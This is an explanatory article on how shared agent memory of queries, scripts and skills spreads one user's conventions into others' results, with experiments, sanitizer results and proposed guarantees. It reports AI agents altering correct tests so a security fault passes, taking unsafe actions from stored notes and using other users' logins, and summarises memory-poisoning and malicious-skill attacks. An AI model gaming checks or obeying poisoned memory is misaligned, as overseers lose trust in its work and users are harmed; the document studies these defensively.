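# Protecting shared agent memory when it stores code and procedures: validation, scope, provenance and versions

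## How agents that serve many people store and reuse work

Shared agent memory is a store of past work that an AI agent keeps and draws on when it serves other people. An agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses a step towards a goal, carries it out with tools such as a database connection or a code interpreter, and uses the result to choose the next step. Early agents started every task from scratch. Many now save notes, queries, scripts and instructions, and a company may run one agent with a single shared store for a whole department. Saved work speeds up later tasks, but it can also cause errors. A query that was right for one person's request may give the next person a wrong number, and rewording the text around the query does not change what it computes.

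Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, find several reasons to keep such a store. The agent repeats less work, fits itself to a user or a codebase, and adapts without anyone retraining the model. They worry that a stored item can steer later actions when nobody has reviewed the conditions for using it since the agent saved it. A procedure that worked once may run again long after the circumstances that suited it have changed.

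### Writing, reading and answering

An analyst on a hospital's data team might ask a shared agent for the three most frequent procedures and specify that, for a utilization review, a procedure repeated on the same patient counts once. The agent writes a database query, answers correctly and saves the exchange. Some days later, a colleague asks for the three most frequent procedures without saying how to count repeats. The agent finds the earlier exchange in its store and works from it.

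The case comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, who describe systems of this kind with three operations. Let $S_t$ be the shared state at step $t$, meaning everything the agent has kept from past interactions and can reuse for other users. A user $u_t$ sends a request $x_t$, and the agent returns an answer $y_t$ and perhaps takes actions $a_t$, such as running a query. The write operation $W$ then updates the store:

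$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

At a later step $t'$ someone else sends a request. The read operation $R$ picks out the part of the store that the agent will see, and the agent function $f$ turns the new request and that extract into an answer and actions:

$$z_{t'} = R(S_{t'}, u_{t'}, x_{t'}), \qquad (y_{t'}, a_{t'}) = f(u_{t'}, x_{t'}, z_{t'})$$

In the hospital example, the first analyst is the source user and the colleague is the later user. The user's identity appears in all three operations, so a platform could save it with each record and check it at each read, but the model does not require this. The function $f$ receives only the extract $z$. If $W$ discarded the first analyst's reason for wanting unique patients, or $R$ leaves it out of $z$, the agent has to answer without it.

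### Two forms of stored work

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that lets clinicians question hospital databases in plain language. The agent writes Python code, runs it, and revises it if it returns an error. Each entry in its memory, called a record, contains the question, background knowledge about where the relevant data are, and the solution code.

In one of their worked examples, the task is to find the total amount of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, that doctors prescribed to a particular patient. This requires knowing that the prescriptions table lists drugs and the admissions table links patients to hospital stays. The code collects the patient's admission numbers, finds the matching pioglitazone prescriptions and adds up the dose column. It does not use the prescriptions table's column for the unit of each dose. That may well be harmless for this patient,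 but adding doses without comparing their units is a decision about method, and it appears only in the Python code.

The other common form is the skill, a saved procedure in a folder of its own. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out this layout:

```
skill-name/
├── SKILL.md       required: name, description, instructions
├── scripts/       optional: code the agent can run
├── references/    optional: further documents
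└── assets/        optional: templates and data files
```

A skill's main file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions below can take any form. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for handling PDF files, with a main file, two supporting documents and a Python script that extracts every field from a form. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives a smaller sample that pairs guidance on a company's documents and slide decks with a script for applying its template. A team can share a skill folder like any other set of files, but this sample is built around one company's rules and would be a poor guide to anyone else's slides.

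### How stored work reaches a later task

Shi and colleagues' EHRAgent finds old records by comparing questions using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. For each new question, the agent retrieves the records of the four stored questions with the smallest distance from it. When the new question was how many times a given patient had received a pH lab test in the previous month, all four retrieved records were also for "count the number of times" questions, about other patients and treatments. None of the four examples the researchers had written by hand was a counting question.

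Yang and colleagues ran the same agent with a different similarity measure. A small model converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. This can match paraphrases that a character count would miss. Both measures compare only the requests, not the solution code or the identity of the person who asked.

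EHRAgent then adds the four retrieved records to its prompt as examples. They come after descriptions of the tables and available functions, and before the new question, its background knowledge and the word "Solution" followed by a blank, which the language model fills in. Because the records contain finished programs for similar questions, the model can use one as a template and change little more than the patient number and the name of the test. This reuse is the intended benefit of the design, but it also lets a choice buried in an old program pass into a new one.

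Agents load skills in stages. At first, the agent has only each installed skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a description looks relevant, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens the remaining files only when the task calls for them. It can run a script without loading the script's text. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because it saves space in the prompt and the same code behaves the same way each time, but it also means the model may use a program it has never read.

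### What counts as an artifact

Here, an artifact is any stored item that is later run, copied or followed as a procedure, whatever its file type. Some artifacts are less obvious than a Python script.

A saved query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is an artifact if an agent will run or adapt it, but not if it sits in an audit log that no agent reads. A prose checklist also counts, because an agent that works through it is following a procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines skills as reusable procedural artifacts and includes review checklists among them. A checklist with the line "count each patient once" can skew a ranking just as SQL can, though a filter that edits text is more likely to catch the instruction in a checklist than in SQL.

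A cached plan, such as a saved list of tables to load and join in a certain order, counts as an artifact once an agent replays it. EHRAgent's plans are clearly artifacts because they are Python programs.

Configuration files can be either data or artifacts. A file that records a server's address is data, while a file such as AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents standing instructions for a project, is an artifact. A settings file with the single line `count_mode: unique_patients` would also be an artifact, even though it looks like data, because it selects the method that a later job will use.

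A platform has to classify these items when it saves them, before anyone knows how later tasks will use them. The cautious policy is to classify an item as an artifact if an agent could retrieve it and then run, copy or follow it.

### Why anyone shares a store

Shi and colleagues measured how memory affects EHRAgent's accuracy on questions about MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The agent answered 51.73% of questions correctly without memory and 58.97% with a memory that held only solutions already known to be correct. When the researchers instead saved every program that ran to completion, right or wrong, accuracy fell to 53.24%, and on the hardest group of questions the agent did worse than with no memory (34.48% against 42.74%). Saving only correct solutions requires an answer key, which a working hospital doesn't have, so saving every completed program is probably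 closer to practice.

The best evidence from real users comes from GitHub (2026), whose Copilot agents share a memory for each code repository. In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had the memory and 83% when it did not. The memory holds short statements of fact with pointers to the lines of code that support them, so the test shows that sharing knowledge helps but is weaker evidence about sharing runnable code. GitHub has since turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

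OpenAI's internal data agent is closer to the hospital example. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) gives one example, chosen by the company, of a question that took the agent 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory. Without memory, the agent was still working on it after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. After asking the user, the agent saves corrections and filters that it could not easily infer from the data, either to that user's own memory or to a global one. A filter in the global memory can affect the queries of colleagues who had no part in the original conversation.

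*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes an agent that operated desktop programs, wrote skills from its own attempts and could fetch them in later rounds. In the image editor GIMP, it went through 26 tasks 35 times and ended with 27 skills. Of its recorded skill calls, 43.3% fetched a skill created during a different task. The agent's average score was 80.2% once the library had opened, against 74.4% for a matching agent whose library stayed empty. However, each score comes from one run, and a call shows only that the agent fetched a skill, not that the skill helped. The study covered sharing between tasks, not between separate users with their own rules.

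*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a store at the software company SAP that holds code and serves many developers. Each developer's coding assistant keeps its lessons in text files inside the project. When the assistant finishes a task, a script compares those files with an earlier copy and asks the developer's permission to send the differences to a server. There, a series of language-model agents rewrites each contribution as questions and answers, including caveats and a copied code example where the original had them. The pipeline also scans for leaked passwords, unsafe code and personal data, and looks for duplicates. By July 22, 2026, it had processed 900 contributions. Of these, 483 produced 1,144 memories and the other 417 produced none, in most of the reviewed cases because they repeated something already known.

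Each memory carries a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example earns two points, a caveat one, and recency one. Votes from agents and people determine the other six points, which start at three. A new memory with an example and a caveat therefore starts at 7, before anyone has tried it. Dhanyamraju and Raghav have not yet calibrated the score against success on later tasks or measured whether the store, which only selected teams use, improves results on those tasks. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the curating agents did not solve the original problem, did not see all its constraints, and have not checked that the advice will hold elsewhere.

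### Contamination and poisoning

A convention is a rule that is right for one user's request but may not hold for others. Contamination is the harm to a later user's result when an agent reuses a convention that an earlier user introduced in good faith. In the hospital, the first analyst's saved query contained `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`, which counts patients. The colleague wanted the number of times each procedure took place but got a ranking by patients, with no error message. Yang and colleagues deliberately tried to provoke such failures and succeeded in more than half of their test runs on unfiltered stores.

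Poisoning means deliberately planting harmful content in shared state. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills at ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw assistant, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to get a data-stealing program onto Apple computers. Keeping a store private does not guarantee its safety. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed in experiments that an attacker with only an ordinary user's access can plant records through normal-looking requests. Memory and context poisoning now has its own entry in a list of top risks for agents, and one of the entry's leads discusses it in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026).

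The two problems call for different defenses. A program that steals passwords is bad for everyone who installs it, so a scanner can look for it. `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` is sound code that gave the first analyst the right answer. It was wrong only for the colleague's different question, so inspecting the query alone can't reveal the error.

Defenses against both use some standard software engineering tools. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, so it reveals even a small later change to the file. Static analysis examines code without running it, as SAP's scan does when it searches for unsafe patterns. Access control determines who may read or write something. At GitHub, only contributors with write permission to a repository can trigger the creation of its memories, and only users with read permission can start tasks that use them. Such permissions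 set an artifact's visibility scope, meaning who may retrieve it. Both hospital analysts would have had permission, but permissions don't set an artifact's applicability scope, meaning the conditions under which it gives the right result.

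## What filtering the text of a record removes and what it leaves

The hospital's first analyst told the agent in plain words to count each patient once. One defense is to delete that instruction before a colleague's question retrieves it. Yang and colleagues tested this in April 2026, in the study that supplied the hospital case, on one store that held only conversation and two that also held code. Cleaning the text nearly solved the problem in the conversation store, but a third or more of the test runs still failed in the stores with code.

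### Three types of convention

Yang and colleagues sort conventions by what they change. A semantic convention changes what a term covers. For example, someone building a clinical dashboard asks for the five most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures included. A later user makes the same request without that preference and gets a list that includes cultures.

A transformation convention changes the form of a result, such as by rounding it, truncating it or converting its units. For example, one user asks how many times a patient visited the hospital and wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for an internal dashboard. The next user asks the same question about a patient who visited once, and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.

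A procedural convention changes how the agent does the work. For example, an agent counting activity in a team's chat workspace decides to skip messages with links because they are usually automated, and the user approves. Another user later asks it to rank everyone by total messages, and the agent leaves out messages with links.

The types overlap. Yang and colleagues classify the hospital example, counting unique patients, as procedural, but their instructions to the sanitizer list "unique-only counting" under transformation. The overlap matters because they draw separate conclusions for each type.

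### The sanitizer

When an interaction is saved, the defense calls the language model GPT-4o inside the write operation $W$. The prompt instructs the model to rebuild the interaction so that it is safe to share, keeping only what stays valid for other users. It describes the three types of convention and includes a rule of thumb for requests that consist of a core task plus an added clause, often one that opens with "For" or "Please". The model should keep the task and drop the clause, but retain any constraints the task needs.

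For the hospital agent, the sanitizer returns a new record with the same three fields as the old one (question, background knowledge and solution). For the chat workspace, it returns a cleaned transcript. If it can't produce a safe version, it returns NONE and the system has nothing to share. The sanitizer works at the text level and targets contamination, unlike filters that target poisoned memory.

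Yang and colleagues do not report how often the sanitizer returned NONE. That rate matters because a sanitizer that always returned NONE would cut contamination to zero but leave the agent with no memory of anyone's work.

### How the tests ran

The clinical tests used EHRAgent on MIMIC-III and on eICU, a similar public database with data from many hospitals. The chat tests used the Slack part of MURMUR, a simulated workspace where an agent posts messages, summarizes articles and manages channels. This agent sees the full history of its conversations with every user.

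Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions by hand. Each had to be reasonable for the source user and had to produce a checkable error when the agent applied it to someone else. For each convention, they randomly sampled up to three related questions from the existing test questions to use as later tasks. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the source record, so that a failure with the record present would point to the record. They ran each pairing of a convention and a later task three times with raw records and three times with sanitized ones, resetting the memory between runs. The agent was GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time.

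A program scored the clinical questions by comparing the agent's answer with the benchmark's, ignoring small differences such as capitalization and trailing zeros. For Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behavior reflected the earlier user's convention.

| Store | Type of convention | Conventions | Contaminated, raw | Contaminated, sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Semantic | 3 | 83% | 0% |
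| | Transformation | 3 | 20% | 7% |
| | Procedural | 3 | 67% | 7% |
| | All | 9 | 57% | 6% |
| eICU | Semantic | 3 | 89% | 63% |
| | Transformation | 7 | 67% | 7% |
| | Procedural | 4 | 64% | 50% |
| | All | 14 | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III | Semantic | 3 | 59% | 28% |
| | Transformation | 5 | 69% | 47% |
| | Procedural | 3 | 44% | 41% |
| | All | 11 | 60% | 41% |

In the Slack case, the earlier user left only text, so the agent had nothing to follow once the sanitizer deleted the instruction.

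When the three types of convention are weighted equally, the sanitizer leaves 40% contamination on eICU and 39% on MIMIC-III, the two clinical databases. The overall rates look much better for eICU, in good part because half of its conventions are transformations, the one type that the sanitizer nearly eliminated there.

Contamination from procedural conventions fell least, from 64% to 50% of runs on eICU and from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III. The MIMIC-III figures come from at most 27 runs, since there were three conventions, each with at most three later tasks and three trials per task. If there were 27, the drop is from 12 contaminated runs to 11. Three near-identical trials of the same convention and task also provide less evidence than three separate pairings would. It is safest to conclude that the sanitizer had no measurable effect on procedural conventions on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues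 expect such conventions to resist even a sanitizer that edits code, because they shape the whole program rather than one identifiable piece of it.

### The top three procedures

The hospital example shows how a convention can remain after the cleaning. In the real data, the three procedures with the most uses were venous catheter insertion, breathing tube insertion and tube feeding. Counting patients instead of uses gave a different ranking. The table below uses small, invented numbers so that both counts are easy to follow.

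| Procedure | Uses | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

The first analyst wants each patient counted once, so the right answer is B, C, D. Procedure A drops to fourth because its nine uses involved only three patients. The colleague wants the number of uses, so the right answer is A, B, C.

In simplified form, the agent's record of the first analyst's request looks like this:

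```
question:   What are the top three procedures?
            For a utilization review, count each patient once.
knowledge:  Procedures are in the table procedures_icd.
solution:   SELECT proc FROM procedures_icd
            GROUP BY proc
            ORDER BY COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) DESC
            LIMIT 3
```

After text-level sanitization, it looks like this:

```
question:   What are the top three procedures?
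knowledge:  Procedures are in the table procedures_icd.
solution:   SELECT proc FROM procedures_icd
            GROUP BY proc
            ORDER BY COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id) DESC
            LIMIT 3
```

The colleague needs `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, but the stored query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`. If the agent copies the stored query, the colleague gets B, C and D. Two of the three names are right and the query doesn't return the counts, so the colleague has little reason to suspect an error.

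In one respect the cleaned record is worse than the original. The original question included a request to count patients, and from that alone a careful model could have inferred why the code did so. The sanitizer removed the request, so the same code now appears as the solution to a question it doesn't answer. A model that uses this record as a worked example will interpret "top three procedures" as meaning that it should count patients.

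Despite that drawback, contamination fell at least slightly in the tests for every type on every store. But Yang and colleagues describe cases in which a convention remained in the stored code after sanitization. One source user, working on billing, wanted drug names matched without regard to capitals or punctuation. The sanitizer deleted the request but left the loose matching pattern in the code, and a later user got a wrong average cost. Yang and colleagues report the same kind of failure for a question about a patient's respiration.

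Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that agents copy this way in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran three agents, including EHRAgent, through long sequences of tasks and measured how similar each new request was to the requests in the retrieved records, and how similar the new output was to the stored outputs. The more similar the requests were, the more closely the agent followed the old solution, including its mistakes. Most of these runs used the small model GPT-4o-mini, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

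Errors could also build up over time. With a fixed memory of 100 records, EHRAgent answered 16.9% of 2,392 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it saved every solution it produced, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only those that matched an answer key. But this check would not have helped the colleague, because the first analyst's query would have passed it.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

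Yang and colleagues divide the failures on the clinical databases into wrong answers and missing ones. An answer is missing when the agent's code crashed or returned nothing, and the user can see this and ask again. A wrong answer is harder to notice because it looks like any other answer.

On eICU with raw records, 71% of runs were contaminated and 98% of those ended in a wrong answer, so about 70% of all runs were silently wrong. Sanitizing reduced this to about 28%. On MIMIC-III, wrong answers made up 59% of failures both before and after sanitizing, or about 35% of all runs before and 24% after. A department using this agent and sanitizer on the same mix of requests would still get a plausible wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

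Yang and colleagues' explanation is that questions about MIMIC-III need more complicated queries, which are more likely to break when a foreign convention gets into them. On eICU, the altered query usually still runs.

The missing answers may have another cause, however. The clinical store began with four seed records, exactly as many as EHRAgent retrieves for each question, so when the later user's agent retrieved the source record, one seed record dropped out of the prompt. Some of the crashes could come from losing that useful example rather than from gaining a record with a convention. A comparison run that stores the source user's question and solution without the convention would separate the two effects.

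### How often a later user would meet the record

The store of five records also makes retrieval close to certain. The agent retrieved four of the five, and Yang and colleagues wrote the source questions to resemble the later ones, so they expected the source record to come up by design. Leaving aside errors with other causes, the chance that a later request goes wrong in a real store has two factors:

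$$P(\text{contaminated}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The study's percentages estimate the second factor. If one in ten requests on a busy platform retrieved a record with an unsuitable convention, a 41% rate would mean that about 4% of all requests went wrong. Nobody has published an estimate of the first factor for a store of queries like the hospital's.

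The closest measurement concerns passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), So, Liu and colleagues filled a shared store with 763 past logins of 99 simulated users and counted how often a search retrieved another user's login. With their main settings, another user's login was among the five retrieved notes for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.

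When a DeepSeek model worked from the retrieved notes, it acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs, or in 3 of 60 when the notes read like facts about the current user. In a stress test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with a single login belonging to someone else, worded as the user's record. Seven models each used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Restoring the user's own login beside it cut misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

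The five-record clinical store is closer to the stress test than to the ordinary search, because it held one record that closely matched the new question and no competing records. In a larger store, the colleague's question might also bring up queries that count uses, and the agent might prefer one of those. But a foreign login contains a username that doesn't match the person asking, a clue that `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` lacks. It's hard to say which difference matters more, so the second factor could be lower or higher in practice than the tests suggest.

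### What counts as a wrong answer

The clinical tests count an answer as contaminated if it differs from the benchmark's reference answer, which Shi and colleagues produced by running the SQL query that came with each question. For "What are the top three frequent procedures?", the query counts the number of times each procedure was used. In a real hospital the question is ambiguous, and some colleagues who asked it would be happy with a count of patients instead. The tests reliably show that the stored record changed the answer, but they can't show how often a real user would have objected.

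The scoring also counts minor and serious mistakes the same. A hospital bill rounded to the nearest dollar fails the comparison, just as a wrong ranking does. On Slack, an unrequested "Action item" line at the end of a summary counts as contamination, and so does a survey posted to the wrong channel, where it reaches half as many people as it should. Someone deciding whether to share a store would want to know how many of the failures were serious.

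### Did the sanitizer touch the code?

The sanitizer's prompt requires three fields, including the solution, and does not forbid the model from editing the code. But Yang and colleagues say the sanitizer cleaned the question and the background knowledge and left the solution unchanged, and they attribute the remaining contamination to this.

The prompt describes conventions as clauses in a request and doesn't explain how to recognize one in a program, so GPT-4o may have copied the code unchanged. The 33% and 41% are therefore results for a sanitizer aimed at wording. They are not evidence that cleaning code fails, because nobody in this study tried to do it.

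If the code always stayed the same, it is hard to explain why transformation conventions on eICU fell from 67% to 7%. The agent may have written its own code once the example no longer included the instruction. The sanitizer may also have deleted the odd rounding function, which would be an easy edit for GPT-4o, or returned NONE. Counting how many stored solutions changed and how many records disappeared would show which of these happened.

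Yang and colleagues favor the first explanation and connect it to the complexity of the databases. In their setup, MIMIC-III has 17 tables, the average query uses 2.7 of them, and more than half of the queries need at least three joins, which link one table to another. They argue that such queries are hard to write from scratch, so the agent copies the retrieved query along with its convention. On eICU, which is simpler, the agent can write a query without copying the retrieved one.

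If a complicated database makes the agent copy more, that could plausibly explain why 47% contamination remained for transformation conventions on MIMIC-III and only 7% on eICU. It doesn't explain why the other two types survived better on eICU, semantic conventions at 63% against 28% and procedural conventions at 50% against 41%. Yang and colleagues attribute the procedural result to the structure of those conventions, but they don't offer a similar explanation for the semantic one.

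The two databases differed in their conventions as well as their complexity. A proper test would keep the conventions fixed and vary the number of tables, or keep the database fixed and measure how much of each stored query the agent copied.

The study's main comparison, between conversation and code, also calls for caution, because Slack and the clinical databases differ in their tasks, scoring and conventions as well as in what they store. The individual cases are convincing evidence that code carried the conventions through the filtering. Running EHRAgent without the solution field in its records would have tested this directly.

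### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated these tests on a model more recent than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A better model might detect that a stored query counts patients when the new question doesn't require it, but it might also follow plausible-looking examples more faithfully. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 provide some indirect evidence, although none of them puts one user's unlabeled code into another user's prompt.

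The closest study is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 on memories from harmless interactions. In one experiment, an agent spent ten sessions on small programs that were correct and locked against editing, but whose tests were out of date. The right repair was to update the test, and the agent kept a note of what it had learned. It was then given programs with a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights, and a correct test that caught the fault. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the problem.

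In 82% of runs with its note, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without a note. The rates were 41% and 5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 96% and 36% for GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5 did this in only 5% of runs with a note and none without. A safety filter cut short 39% of its runs with a note, and excluding those raises the 5% to about 9%. So a procedure that was right in one place still misleads most of these newer models in another, though it misleads the strongest one much less often.

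These notes were prose, belonged to a single user, and were always in the agent's view. Liang and colleagues leave memory shared across users for later work. In a separate experiment, users told the agent during minor chores to stop asking for confirmation, and a model graded how broad a permission each resulting note expressed. Notes with narrower wording still led to unsafe actions on high-stakes tasks in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes, so a defense that approved the narrower notes based on their wording would have prevented very little. Liang and colleagues conclude that checking a defense requires watching what the agent does.

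The stress test with logins also used mostly recent models, and an unlabeled record misled all seven. The third study, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports much lower numbers under easier conditions. It tested four models on a coding benchmark in which every user has personal rules, such as how to name functions. In one version, the agent could also retrieve other users' rules. Each of these was labeled with its owner, and the prompt instructed the agent not to let them override the current user's rules.

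The agent had seen other users' rules in 4,904 failed tasks, and an audit confirmed that it had applied one of those rules in 166 of them (3.4%). The share ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4. These percentages are shares of failures, and the audit could confirm only cases that a screening model had picked out, so the figures aren't comparable with the 41% from MIMIC-III. In one confirmed case, the current user required function names to end in `_y`, and another user required them to contain `chx`. When asked for a function to find the greatest common divisor, the agent named it `fn_gcd_chx`.

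## What a defense would have to guarantee

The hospital's stored query ran without errors, changed no data and gave the first analyst the right ranking. Someone who calls such a query "safe to reuse" could mean any of these, or that it will give the next person the right answer. A defense may guarantee one of these properties without guaranteeing the others.

### Five properties

Let $c$ be a stored artifact, $D$ the state of the database, and $c(D)$ the result of running $c$ on $D$. Let $A(u, x, D)$ be the answer that user $u$ wants when sending request $x$. The subscript $s$ marks the source user and $\ell$ the later user.

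Identity means that the code the agent runs is the code that someone approved. A content hash can confirm it.

Containment means that the code $c$ stays within its declared permissions $P$. If $E(c, D)$ is the set of everything $c$ reads, writes or sends when the database contains $D$, then $E(c, D)$ must lie inside $P$ for every $D$. For some code, a formal proof can establish this.

Correctness for the source request means that $c$ gives the source user the right answer on every database state, not only on the day's data. Every state matters because two different queries can return the same results by chance. In a hospital where no patient ever had the same procedure twice, for example, counting patients and counting uses would give identical rankings. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, treats two queries as different if their results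 differ on at least one database state.

Fit is the same condition with the later user's request in place of the source user's.

Recoverability means that the platform can withdraw the artifact, every copy of it, and every item derived from it, a set written here as $\mathrm{Der}(c)$. Ding and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include undoing the decisions that the artifact affected. Withdrawal alone does not do this, since deleting a query does not correct a ranking that someone has already pasted into a report.

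| Property | Condition | The stored procedure query |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $c_{\text{run}} = c_{\text{approved}}$ | Holds if nobody has altered the text |
| Containment | $E(c, D) \subseteq P$ for every $D$ | Holds: it reads one permitted table |
| Correctness for the source request | $c(D) = A(u_s, x_s, D)$ for every $D$ | Holds: the first analyst wanted patients counted |
| Fit | $c(D) = A(u_\ell, x_\ell, D)$ for every $D$ | Fails: the colleague wanted uses counted |
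| Recoverability | $S \cap \mathrm{Der}(c) = \varnothing$ after withdrawal | Holds if the platform can find all the copies |

When an agent adapts a stored program, it produces new code that an identity check on the original does not cover. The other conditions then have to hold for the adapted code.

Ding and colleagues describe each stored item by its authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. A platform can attach all six to an item when it saves it. Scope defines the users, tasks, tools, times or groups for which the item may be used. It is the closest of the six to fit, but nobody can judge whether an item fits a request that has not been made yet.

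Success on one property is weak evidence of success on another. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory that several people share, separately scores usefulness to authorized users, access control and deletion. No method tested did well on all three.

### Why inspecting the query cannot guarantee fit

The central argument is short:

1. The same query is right for the first analyst and wrong for the colleague.
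2. A check that reads only the query returns the same verdict for both of them.
3. If the check approves the query, the colleague gets a wrong ranking. If it rejects the query, the first analyst loses a correct one.

In symbols, a check of this kind is a function $g(c)$ that returns 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". A guarantee of fit would require

$$g(c) = 1 \iff c \text{ fits } (u, x)$$

for every user and request. Since $c$ fits $(u_s, x_s)$ but not $(u_\ell, x_\ell)$, no function of $c$ alone can satisfy this. The size of the model doing the checking makes no difference. A check that rejects everything would never let a misfit through, but then there would be nothing to share.

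Letting the check also read the request helps when the request states the rule, as the first analyst's did, but not when two people use the same words for different things. Yang and colleagues give the example "Count patients last year." One user means the calendar year, for which the answer is 0. Another says they mean the past 12 months and gets 2. A third means the calendar year without saying so, and gets 2 because the agent has kept the second user's meaning.

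A definition from Sullutrone and colleagues covers such cases. They call a question ambiguous, relative to a database and a body of background knowledge, if at least two non-equivalent queries answer it correctly. Their plainest example is "What are my courses?", which has a different right query for each student. Whether an artifact fits therefore depends on the particular person's request, and when the question is ambiguous, the relevant fact about that request may be missing from both the code and the wording.

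The argument rules out a guarantee, but code inspection can still catch some misfits. One of Yang and colleagues' source users wanted hospital costs multiplied by 2 for a billing summary, and a reviewer would question an unexplained `* 2`. A misapplied `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)` is harder to spot because it looks ordinary.

The argument also does not show that misfits are common. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes only 2 of 125 confirmed functional failures to an agent applying a skill outside its proper scope. That category covers only skills whose name or description misled the agent about when to use them, so a skill on the right subject with the wrong counting rule might well be counted in another category. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills, a figure that combines two different faults.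 Neither number measures how often one user's convention spoils another user's result.

### Possible ways around the argument

An organization could fix one meaning for each common term. If the hospital decides that "frequent" refers to the number of uses unless a request says otherwise, a platform can compare stored queries with that rule and label or refuse the first analyst's query. This works for the terms it covers because the platform now has a specification to check the query against. But a fixed definition can't settle what "my department" means, and someone has to keep the definitions consistent. Sullutrone and colleagues include a category for knowledge bases that define the same concept in two incompatible ways.

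Asking the user supplies the missing fact directly and can greatly improve accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 171 underspecified database questions and a simulated user who could clarify them. Accuracy rose from 22.8% without any conversation to 74.3% with it. The study included only questions that the agent could solve when given every clarification, so most of the remaining errors probably come from things it never asked. On average, it asked about 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in each question. When told to plan its clarifying questions first, it planned 4.1 but asked 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and wrote the query.

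Forcing the agent to ask roughly ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but about half of the questions were unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. Li and colleagues got more efficient results by requiring the agent to ask or explicitly drop every question on a list before it can submit. Compared with only instructing the agent to plan, this requirement cut the share of wrong answers with an unresolved ambiguity from 10.5% to 8.2%.

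Other studies also find that asking clarifying questions helps and that agents ask too rarely. In *DSABench* (2026), agents picked exactly the right databases 18–20% of the time without asking and 58–61% of the time after a single question. The ten models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested judged about half of the ambiguous questions answerable without clarification. When a model asked and got a relevant reply, its queries were on average within 3 points of the accuracy it reached when told the meaning in advance. Neither Sullutrone and colleagues nor Li and colleagues gave the agent a coworker's finished query. Doing so could make the problem worse, because a stored query already contains a decision about how to count, and the agent may not realize there is anything to ask.

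A capable model might notice the mismatch unprompted. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) offers some support. When agents could find only general skills not written for their tasks, Claude scored 3.0 points above its result without skills, while Kimi and Qwen fell slightly below theirs. But an irrelevant skill is easier to dismiss than a query on exactly the right subject.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes a closer case. The agent plays puzzle games without instructions and saves what it learns as scripts and notes. Its three runs with Claude Opus 5 each cleared at least 179 of 183 levels, yet all three made the same error in one game. The direction that brought two markers together in level 4 was reversed in level 5, and the agent carried the old direction over. Checking the records of level 4 would not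 have exposed the error, because the direction was correct for that level. The agent found out when the markers moved the wrong way, whereas a database returns a wrong ranking without an error message. Even a model that notices that the stored query counts patients has to guess or ask which count the colleague wants.

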